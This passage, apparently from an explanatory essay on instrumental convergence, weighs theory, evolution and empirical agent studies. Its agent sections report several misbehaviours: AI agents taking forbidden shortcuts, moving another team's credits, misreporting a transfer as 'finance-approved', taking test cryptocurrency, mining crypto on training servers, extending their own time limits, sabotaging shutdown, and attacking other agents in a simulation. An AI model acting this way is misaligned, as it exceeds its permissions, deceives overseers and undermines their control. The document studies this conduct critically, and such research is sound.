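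To check whether real models behave like this, the researchers had another language model sort thousands of solutions by strategy. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the untrained Qwen model used 3.24 strategies on average, and the trained one used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 attempts. For one programming problem, all 16 of the untrained model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster search. The untrained model might have found that search with more attempts, so this is only weak evidence of a new ability.

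On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the trained model got 33% right on a single attempt and the untrained model 16%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model solved 27 and the trained model 25. On the 2025 examination, the trained model led 25 to 23 with the same number of attempts. A difference of two problems is weak evidence either way. On BoxNet, a task the untrained model rarely succeeded at, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

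Each further gain also required more computing. On the 2024 examination, Qwen's score rose by roughly four percentage points each time the researchers doubled the computing used for mathematics training. When they trained for longer on a mixture of mathematics and programming, the average score began to level off.

### What a competent agent must know about its world

These experiments start with a model that already has broad knowledge. A theorem from Google DeepMind starts instead with an agent that can do well at many tasks, and shows what that agent must have learned.

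Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a world with a finite number of states in *General agents contain world models*. Every state can be reached from every other, and an agent's action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. People can give the agent a goal of several steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between two such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

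Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a certain other state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate, P̂, that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a worn machine starts 70% of the time when a robot presses its button, and the robot's failure rate, δ, is 0.1. If the robot is competent at goals of up to 11 steps, we can estimate the 70% from its choices to within about 22 percentage points. The error is at most 7 points at 101 steps and 2 points at 1,001 steps.

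The proof relies on the agent's choices in a series of bets. Suppose the robot will press the button ten times, and it can aim for the machine to start either at most r times or more than r times. A perfect robot picks the likelier option. When r is 6, it should aim for more than 6 starts, which has a 65% chance. When r is 7, it should switch to aiming for at most 7, which has a 62% chance. Someone who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the machine starts between about 65% and 74% of the time, because the robot's choices depend on that probability, even though it may never have stated it.

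A competent agent therefore has a world model, in the sense that its behaviour contains enough information to predict what actions will do. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

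The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises must still learn about its world if its chance of success is more than half the best possible, although the estimates are less accurate.

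An agent that cares only about the very next state, however, can choose perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

Next-word prediction is also a short-term objective, but it requires more than choosing one option. The loss is lowest when the model gives every possible next word its true probability, so a good predictor has to learn those probabilities directly, which makes it a model of text. How much it learns about the world depends on how much of the world the text describes, which is why the Othello model learned about a board and GPT-3 learned about capital cities.

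The theorem supports the classic argument less than it may seem to, because it concerns an agent that is competent at many goals, not one. A robot whose only goal is to reach the kitchen can follow a single memorised route perfectly with no information about where the other doors lead. Richens and colleagues note that recovering the full model requires observing the agent under several goals.

A paperclip maximiser could need a broad world model if its one final goal led to many different instrumental goals. It might have to mend a press, find a new supplier and settle a strike, in whatever order the problems arose. To do all this well, it would need an accurate model of the parts of the world involved. But a simple machine with the same goal, such as the controller of the stamping press, might never develop one. Richens and colleagues point out that training an agent to handle a wide range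 of real tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

### Chollet's objection and the no-free-lunch theorem

In 2017, when the best-known AI systems played Go or labelled photographs, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. His essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" described humans as specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He argued that a mind can solve only the kinds of problem that its body, upbringing and surroundings have prepared it for, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping.

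Chollet supported this with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose the eight possible sequences of three coin flips are equally likely. Any rule for predicting the third flip from the first two will be right for exactly four of them, so a rule that does better on some sequences must do worse on others.

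Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that we don't live in a world where all sequences are equally likely. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row will probably do so again. He gives the example of Laplace's rule, which after M heads and N tails sets the probability of another head at

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about two-thirds. A rule that always gives 73% does well with one particular coin, while Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well with that coin and also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, because they can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. None of these methods works in every imaginable world, but in the real world they run clearly from narrower to broader. Yudkowsky adds that people, unlike octopuses, can walk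 on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it.

Yudkowsky was right that the theorem applies just as much to people as to machines, so it can't show that a machine will be no broader than a Go program. The same language model can now write a proof, repair a program and draft a letter, so an AI doesn't have to be as specialised as those of 2017.

Chollet's broader point about experience has held up better. The range of a language model's abilities depends heavily on its training data, and a model trained on mathematics may still be unable to solve a Zebra puzzle. Chollet also argued that most human intelligence lies outside individual brains, in books, tools and institutions; language models gained their broad abilities by learning from that store.

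AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, and Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not learn general reasoning without human data. That remains possible, but the first broadly capable systems learned from Internet text, a route he had also mentioned when he asked of a superhuman AI, "It can't eat the Internet?"

Chollet later designed ARC-AGI, a test of adapting to unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. Chollet says the first version is the most basic possible test of this ability, and that a system that passes it has at least some of the ability, in a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. OpenAI's o3 model passed it in December 2024. The two small models that had practised mainly on mathematics scored 0% and 0.5%.

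## Language-model agents: what they do when given an arbitrary task

Omohundro's chess robot already understands money, programmers and its own hardware before it improves anything. The closest thing to it today is a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result, and repeats until it decides it has finished. People can give such an agent almost any task, so researchers can test whether it pursues the things Omohundro predicted.

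If the argument is right, agents will seek resources, survival and greater ability, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. An agent might take another team's computing budget to finish a job and still not resist being switched off afterwards. The same action can also have different causes. An agent may take money because it has worked out that money would help with its task, which is the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro described. It may instead take money because it was practically instructed to, because its training text is full of stories in which machines do so, or because its training happened to reward something similar.

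### How much depends on the wording

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in which a model might propose avoiding shutdown, copying itself, gaining extra access or deceiving people.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models on these scenarios, ending each prompt with one of two short instructions. The first was to put the model's objective first and protect its ability to act, and the second was to be open and accept being overridden. Another language model classed 81.7% of the larger instruction-following model's answers as instrumental convergence with the first instruction and 2.8% with the second.

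Neither ending is neutral, so we can't infer from these figures what the model would do if left alone. But they suggest that obedience explains most of the behaviour, since a model with a strong goal of its own wouldn't give it up because of a sentence or two. A defender of the classic argument can reply that people want agents that finish their work, so they will write prompts with endings much like the first.

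Hoscilowicz's results don't answer He's question about reinforcement learning. With the first ending, the small model's long-reasoning version scored higher than its ordinary version (81.7% against 71.8%), but the large model's long-reasoning version scored lower than its ordinary version (73.2% against 81.7%). The versions also differ in more than one part of their training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the differences in score.

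More realistic tests produce much lower rates. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave agents opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals in four settings. Without special prompting, the agents almost never took them. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro in one setting. Prompts the researchers wrote to encourage independence and the pursuit of goals could raise the rates greatly, but prompts from commercial products rarely did. According to Elstner's summary, removing a single tool could cut the rate from 59% to 7%.

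### Shortcuts in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) kept the task the same and varied how useful a forbidden shortcut was, to separate instrumental reasoning from obedience. They gave ten models seven office-style jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a computer shuts down. Each job had an official method and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the shutdown. The prompts never suggested the shortcut.

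The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Each condition below had 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official method works | 1.9% |
| Same, but the prompt stresses that success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 0.5% |
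| Shortcut forbidden, official method doesn't work | 17.6% |

The fourth and fifth rows are the best evidence for instrumental reasoning. The agents had permission in both, but took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and only once when it didn't. If they were just imitating stories about power-hungry machines, the shortcut's usefulness should have mattered less. Most agents that took a shortcut had tried the official method first.

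Even when the shortcut was the only way to finish, the agents did not take it in more than 80% of runs. When one job ran out of money, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Both models had the same reason to take the credits, so the difference in their behaviour fits Thorstad's point that an agent can have a use for something without pursuing it.

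The rates also varied greatly between models. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, the shortcut rate fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the rules. It fell by the same amount when they gave the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that usefulness is part of the cause, but say their results neither confirm the instrumental convergence thesis nor show coherent planning against users. However, some agents misreported what they had done, including one that described an unapproved transfer as "finance-approved". The jobs were too short to test whether an agent would gather resources for later use.

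### Taking money, time and computing power

A similar case occurred at OpenAI in October 2026. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reported that the agent took tokens from a test version of Ethereum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the agent used them to pay a transaction fee that the task required. This looks like instrumental reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that agents try to get as much money as possible, because the agent needed only enough to pay a fixed fee.

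*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an earlier system, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI to automate research. It proposes ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers. In one run, the system tried to extend its time limit from two hours to four, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

This may also have been instrumental reasoning, since more time would have helped the system finish. But programmers often raise a time limit when a program runs too long, and the model had probably seen many such edits in its training text. In either case, the system was trying to give an experiment more time, which isn't evidence that it had a goal of surviving after the experiment ended. The extra hours also wouldn't have made it more capable.

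The best-known case is harder to interpret. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME that learned to do programming and other multi-step work. A firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers compared the times with their logs and found that an agent had made unauthorised network connections and mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. They wrote that these actions were neither requested nor needed for the tasks, and called them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning.

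Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to warnings about convergent instrumental goals. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* attributed the behavior to reinforcement learning and said the agent had not consciously decided to mine.

A forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, went further and said the agent had concluded that money would help with its task. Commenters objected that the researchers never reported such a motive. The post's author replied that the researchers had used the word "instrumental", and that even if the agent had invented its own task, it would have been acquiring resources for a purpose. That is true if the agent wanted the money for something, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

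Another commenter noticed that the account appears in a section about preparing training data, so the agent may have been one of the larger models that produced ROME's training examples. If so, ROME's own reinforcement learning couldn't have caused the behaviour.

The same discussion quotes a later explanation, attributed to Alibaba, that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. If so, the agent was doing its assigned job in a strange way, not seeking money. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the behaviour was unrelated to what the prompts requested. The case is good evidence that agents can misuse computing power, but the reason will remain unclear unless someone publishes the logs.

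### Survival with and without a goal

An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it could resist for instrumental reasons. It could also resist because it has learned from human writing that living things try to stay alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for survival behaviour in a simulated world where agents use up energy and die when they run out. The prompts described the world and the possible actions, but gave no goal.

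In one test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Judging by these percentages, there were probably just six trials of each kind. Five of the eight models tested never attacked under the original prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy.

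The agents had no task, so they weren't trying to survive in order to complete one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models had picked up survival habits from their training text. Calling the situation a game had a large effect, which supports this explanation, since people also write about killing differently when it is part of a game.

In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure, and in some runs the only route crossed deadly poison. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as putting survival before the task. But an agent that cared only about the treasure could also have refused to go, since it couldn't get the treasure if it died. GPT-4.1, which always entered the poison, got less than half as far as it did on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed it.

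Chin (2026) argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that agents resisting shutdown are pursuing their goals and have no survival instinct. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown while solving maths problems. But a follow-up found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the sabotage. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown may misjudge which instruction takes priority.

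### Rewriting their own instructions

Evidence that agents seek greater ability is much scarcer. The most direct test is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), which let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

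In some runs, Stroganov told the models they had no goal. In others he told them to make themselves happier, and in a third group he told them to make themselves better, leaving them to decide what "better" meant. To check the results of the third group, he showed the model its answers to the same question under an old prompt and under the prompt that replaced it, without saying which was which. An answer counted as better only if the model chose it in both orders.

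| Model | Runs that stopped by choice: no goal | Happier | Better | New prompt gave the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 8 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 18 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |

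The models chose to stop in 83% of the runs with no goal, compared with 39% of the runs where their task was to improve. So without a goal, they usually didn't keep improving themselves just because they could. But the instructions for those runs said that stopping immediately was acceptable, which probably encouraged the models to stop.

The models kept editing their prompts, but the later edits rarely improved the answers. The first prompt a model wrote gave a better answer than no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons. After that, a new prompt beat the previous one in only 9 of 60. Grok-4 once described adding the words "health literacy" to a list as "a genuine step forward". Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still didn't stop. Many of its edits replaced one adjective with another, and in 20 comparisons it couldn't reliably tell the new answers from the old.

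These models are now old, and a system prompt is only a small part of what determines a model's ability. A stronger agent that could retrain itself might have more to gain. The models also either had no goal or were assigned improvement as their task, so the experiment didn't test self-improvement as an instrumental goal. A better test would give an agent an unrelated job, such as keeping a company's accounts, and a way to upgrade itself that its instructions don't mention.

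The hyperagents that edit their own code come closer to this. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that nobody asked the agents to build performance records or a memory for later rounds. They suggest that sufficiently capable systems may develop such tools spontaneously when they can edit their own code. The tools helped the agents score higher, so building them could be a simple form of instrumental self-improvement. But the agents were told to modify their code, so they didn't have to decide for themselves that improvement was worthwhile.

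### Where an open-ended goal could come from

Agents usually stop when they finish a task. In online discussions in 2026, some people argued that the classic story of the paperclip maximiser therefore doesn't cover such agents, because the maximiser's goal can never be finished. They added that instrumental convergence wouldn't keep an agent with a finite task going either, since it has no reason to keep collecting money once it has completed the task the money was for. Current models also don't seem to behave like Bostrom's hypothetical agent, which could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32 paperclips.

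Open-ended goals might come from training on tasks that have no natural end. For example, if a developer rewards an agent for its total score in a game that never ends, and doesn't penalise wasted time, the agent might learn to go on collecting points forever. Training on ordinary tasks might also produce an internal goal that happens to be open-ended. The sceptics considered this unlikely, because the goal would have to last beyond a single task, work better in training than simpler habits, and survive any penalty for wasted effort.

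Critics replied that many real objectives, such as being helpful or keeping users engaged, have no end point. The sceptics answered that developers already train models to be helpful, and those models stop without difficulty. One critic thought that they stop mainly because they lose track of very long tasks, and that a more capable model with the same values would keep going. If that is right, the fact that current models stop is weak evidence of how later agents will behave. Researchers could test this explanation by giving successive models the same finite task, plenty of time and no instruction to stop, and checking whether the more capable ones do more unnecessary work.

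People could also deliberately give a capable agent an open-ended goal, such as making the world as good as possible or deciding how a future superintelligence should behave. The agent would then have such a goal without any accident in training. Stroganov's instruction to become "better" was a small example, and several models kept working on it until they ran out of rounds.

A more ambitious reply is that any capable mind will find things worth doing in new situations. If you discovered that your world was a simulation running on someone's computer, you would probably care whether that computer stayed on, although nothing in your life had prepared you to think about it. An AI trained on small tasks might similarly find larger projects once it understood more of the world. The example shows that values can apply far outside the situations in which they formed. But people already care about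 their own lives and about others, and it is less clear that training an agent to fix software gives it any values that would extend so far.

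## Natural selection and the slow growth of human intelligence

Natural selection produced general intelligence in humans using a single criterion, reproductive success. An inherited trait becomes more common if the organisms that carry it leave more surviving offspring. No organism can change that criterion, although the traits that satisfy it vary with the environment. Natural selection therefore provides evidence on two steps of the classic argument, the growing difficulty of improvement and the path from one goal to many abilities. It provides no evidence on whether an agent would have a reason to improve itself, or would act on one, because natural selection is a process without goals.

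Evolved creatures can have goals that differ from the criterion that shaped them. Most people don't try to have as many children as possible. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who was perhaps the cleverest person of his time and had one child. Like the maze agent that heads for red things, people pursue food, sex and status, which led to offspring in their ancestors' environment but may not now.

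### One criterion, millions of species

Biologists have named about two million living species. All of them evolved under the same criterion, reproductive success, and only one builds technology. Judging by numbers, optimising for reproduction usually produces organisms with no brain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that 4–6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, along with about 10¹⁹ insects. The single-celled organisms have no neurons, a fruit fly has about 100,000, and a honeybee has just under a million. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people.

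One reason is that most ways of surviving reward only a few abilities. A tapeworm absorbs the food around it through its skin, so it would gain nothing from a good memory. An animal's body also limits what it can do with intelligence. A dolphin that understood metalworking still couldn't do it without hands or fire.

Another reason is that brains use a lot of energy. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's supply, which could otherwise go to muscles, the immune system or offspring. Yudkowsky argues that in a species near equilibrium, a little extra energy should increase reproductive success by about the same amount whichever organ uses it. If it did more good in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems.

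Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence can also slow an animal's growth to maturity, and that short-lived animals have less time to benefit from learning. The calculation is the same as for the chess robot's upgrades. Suppose an animal can spend two years learning to hunt better instead of breeding, and that this will raise its yearly number of surviving young by 50%. If it has ten years to live, learning is worthwhile because any gain above 25% makes up for the lost breeding time. If it has only five, the gain would have to exceed 67%, so it should start breeding at once.

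### What happens to the sea squirt's brain

Natural selection can also favour less brain. The usual example, which Bostrom uses, is the sea squirt. It loses one nervous system and grows another. The popular story that it eats its brain, which Dennett (1991) told in *Consciousness Explained* as a joke about getting tenure, leaves out the second nervous system.

The larva of the sea squirt *Ciona* swims for a short time without feeding. Its central nervous system has 177 neurons, according to the map in *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis* (Ryan, Lu and Meinertzhagen, 2016). Most of them disappear after the larva settles, and an adult nervous system replaces them, according to *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* (Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026). But Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024)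 found in *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate* that some neurons begin to develop in the larva and survive the change. These appear to become the adult neurons that control the flow of water through the gills.

The adult's brain is larger than the larva's. The animal loses its light-sensing cells, yet *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* reports that adults can still respond to light by contracting their siphons and releasing eggs and sperm. So the sea squirt supports a narrower point than people usually use it to make. It loses the circuits for swimming and finding a rock when it stops doing those things, and builds others for life as a filter feeder.

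A colonial relative, *Botryllus schlosseri*, comes closer to the popular story. Each member lives for about a week. Its brain grows to about 900 neurons, then shrinks over the last four days as its responses to touch weaken, according to *Contributions from both the brain and the vascular network guide behavior*.

Those changes happen within one lifetime, but whole lineages have also lost nervous tissue. Mexican cavefish descend from sighted fish but have lost their eyes and some of the brain tissue used for sight. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites related to jellyfish, have no nervous system, although their ancestors had one. In each case, the selection criterion stayed the same while the animal's surroundings changed, and a simpler animal did better.

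### Three million years of larger brains

In the human lineage, brains grew. The figures below are approximate, because fossil skulls are rare and individuals varied a good deal.

| Species | When it lived | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.5 million years ago | 600 cm³ |
| Early *Homo erectus* | From about 1.8 million years ago | 850 cm³ |
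| Later *Homo erectus* | About 500,000 years ago | 1,050 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | 1,450 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | From about 300,000 years ago | 1,350 cm³ |

Brains grew by roughly 290 cm³ per million years between the time of Lucy, the best-known *Australopithecus* skeleton, about 3.2 million years ago, and early *Homo erectus*. From then until 200,000 years ago, they grew by about 310 cm³ per million years. The growth rate was nearly constant in volume but slowed in percentage terms, since brains grew by 89% in the first period and 59% in the slightly longer second one.

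Brain volume is a poor measure of ability, however. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern people, and von Neumann's wasn't much bigger than anyone else's. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how the brain works, because natural selection can enlarge an organ fairly quickly.

Culture has changed much faster. People began farming about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1450, and people landed on the Moon in 1969. Farming began only about 480 generations ago. At the average rate of the previous three million years, brains would have grown by less than 4 cm³ in that time, or about 0.3%. Some researchers think brains have shrunk a little since then, but others dispute this.

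Human genes kept changing after farming began. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 claim that the rate of change may have risen a hundredfold since then, but much of this may have involved digesting milk and wheat or adapting skin colour to local sunlight. Changes in the brain cannot easily explain how people got from the first farms to the Moon. A better explanation is that people could record what they learned and build on it, and that inventions such as writing and printing made further inventions easier. This was also recursive improvement, but it improved knowledge and tools while the brain stayed much the same.

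### Why natural selection is slow

A human generation lasts about 25 years. A useful gene also needs many generations to spread, and usually disappears by chance before it can. If a new gene raises its carrier's average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N people, then approximately:

- the chance that it will spread to everyone is 2s;
- if it does, this takes 2 ln(N)/s generations.

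In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 takes 875 generations, or nearly 22,000 years, to spread, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. Many genes can spread at the same time if each is useful by itself. But a gene that helps only in combination with another has little advantage until the other is common, so complicated improvements have to happen largely in sequence.

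Mutations also arise without regard to what would help, and the same fatal ones keep recurring. An engineer can imagine a finished design and work towards it, but in evolution every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, which rules out many good designs that would be useless half-finished. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are very efficient but have evolved only a few times, mostly at the scale of molecules.

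Natural selection also does not favour intelligence for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of it acts on other traits, as when immune systems and parasites keep adapting to each other. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A crow can spend years discovering where to find food, but its chicks don't inherit that knowledge, so they must learn from their own experience or by watching others.

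Software avoids several of these limits. Developers can copy a trained system in minutes, with everything it has learned. They can make a change because they expect it to help, put it into every copy at once, and go back to an old version if the change fails. They can also test for the abilities they want.

Good changes may also become harder to find, as they did for Eurisko, and an early design may prove to be a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a type of nervous system might become established because it arose first, even if another type would have led to greater intelligence. Engineers could likewise settle on a type of AI with less potential than another, although they are better able than evolution to start again.

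Software also has to wait for experiments. If an experiment that can't be hurried takes one month of a three-month cycle, making all the other work instantaneous will make the cycle only three times as fast. Yudkowsky accepts that this is a serious limit in some fields, such as particle physics and astronomy, where researchers who thought faster would mostly spend longer waiting to use an accelerator or telescope. But he notes that many laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which suggests that the speed of their equipment isn't what holds them back.

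### The arithmetic of 120,000 generations

At 25 years per generation, three million years is 120,000 human generations. The table shows how long 120,000 cycles would take at other speeds, including the speeds of two systems that improved by repeated testing.

| Length of one cycle | Time for 120,000 cycles |
|---|---|
| 25 years (a human generation) | 3 million years |
| 3 months | 30,000 years |
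| 4 hours (a new Darwin Gödel Machine agent) | 55 years |
| 22 minutes (a round of AlphaGo Zero's training) | 5 years |

If developers released a new version of a program every three months, its cycles would be a hundred times as fast as human generations. The program would still need 30,000 years to go through as many cycles as there are human generations in three million years. A shorter cycle is therefore not enough by itself to produce rapid growth in intelligence. AlphaGo Zero's cycles were short enough to make a large difference, but few useful tests of general ability are as quick as its games.

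To cover the same distance in ten years with three-month cycles, software would have only 40 cycles, and each would have to achieve as much as 3,000 generations did. That sounds like a great deal, but each generation achieved very little. Brains grew by about 900 cm³ over the whole period, which is 7.5 cubic millimetres per generation, or less than a thousandth of one per cent. Tripling a quantity in 40 cycles takes gains of only 2.8% each. (Brain volume is just a convenient example here, since nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a scale that covers *Australopithecus* and software.)

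We could also count improvements instead of generations. If each improvement gave a 3% advantage and depended on the one before, only about 137 could spread in 120,000 generations. Software that made one comparable improvement every three months would need 34 years. This is much too simple, because many genes spread at once and the steps can overlap. But it shows how the estimate can fall from 30,000 years to a few decades if each three-month cycle delivers a finished improvement. The case for rapid progress in software depends on gains being that large and staying so as the easier improvements run out.

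Short cycles matter most when the gains build on one another. Yudkowsky's example is the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and some of them arrived late, so the number of neutrons took two minutes to double. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Two readings of human evolution

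Yudkowsky argues that human evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns to intelligence. If each advance had been much harder than the last, later ones should have taken far longer. Instead, he sees a roughly steady or slightly accelerating pace in brain size, tools and the evidence for language. Brains also had to grow to only three or four times their earlier size, which counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

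He also infers from the growth of human ancestors' brains that better brain designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. If a species already outwits every deer it hunts and has no other use for intelligence, a mutation that makes its brain more energy-efficient should lead natural selection to favour a smaller brain that does the same job. Human ancestors instead evolved larger brains that used more energy, much as people can spend more on lighting overall when lighting becomes cheaper.

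Natural selection made those improvements. No *Homo erectus* redesigned its own brain, and even modern people have used their discoveries to improve tools and schools rather than their own neurons. Yudkowsky reasons that if natural selection produced steady gains through blind trial and error, a mind that could apply its growing intelligence to its own design should make accelerating gains. He expects such a mind either to stall early, because it isn't clever enough to find worthwhile improvements, or to improve very rapidly.

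One difficulty is that selection pressure for intelligence probably rose. As human ancestors came to depend on tools, speech and alliances, more of the competition between them would have depended on intelligence. Steady progress under increasing pressure could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that each useful mutation must still have given a fairly large advantage, or it would rarely have spread. That is true of the advantage in offspring, but he admits that competition for mates can give someone who is only slightly cleverer a much larger family. Being slightly cleverer than a rival doesn't give a chemist a similarly large advantage in chemistry.

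Another difficulty is that AI need not follow the route that human ancestors took. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be astonished if engineers who had built an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* needed another 90 years to match *Homo sapiens*, because the two brains have so much in common. Language models could write essays and programs before robots could climb a tree as well as an ape. Because AI acquires abilities in such a different order, the intervals between fossils are only a loose guide to how quickly it will progress.

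The economist Robin Hanson gives more weight to culture, and he debated the question at length online with Yudkowsky and colleagues, beginning in 2008. Hanson argues that people pulled ahead of other apes mainly because they could share what they learned, and that a capable mind consists largely of accumulated facts, skills and methods. If so, a better basic design is less important than Yudkowsky supposes. Since new knowledge comes from many people and firms, Hanson also doubts that one machine could get far ahead of all the others. He still thinks AI could speed up growth until the world economy doubles in size every month to every year.

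If culture explains most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, the gain may have been a one-time event. A species that can't share knowledge might benefit enormously from being able to share 1% of it, but much less from going from 1% to 99%. In that case, we would have no reason to expect another leap of the same size from an AI with a better brain than ours. Yudkowsky's best reply is that the printing press seems to have brought very large benefits long after people could speak and write. He also finds it unlikely that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold.

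Language models partly support Hanson, since their breadth comes from the stored knowledge of human culture. But they also show that a machine can take in that knowledge quickly, so even if content matters more than design, a machine need not accumulate content at a human pace.

### A chimpanzee a million times faster

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel asks whether a chimpanzee's brain would quickly reach human intelligence if it ran a million times as fast. It would do a million years of thinking in one year, but it would still think like a chimpanzee. If it wouldn't reach human intelligence, Kruel sees no reason to expect a sped-up human mind to far exceed human intelligence.

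Yudkowsky largely agrees about speed. He points out that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons, and he expects better ways of thinking to matter more. They differ over whether a human-level mind could find those better ways. People, unlike chimpanzees, have designed AI systems that surpass their own abilities at some kinds of thinking. The comparison is therefore a good argument that speed alone isn't enough, but a weaker argument that a mind already able to do AI research couldn't find better ways of thinking.

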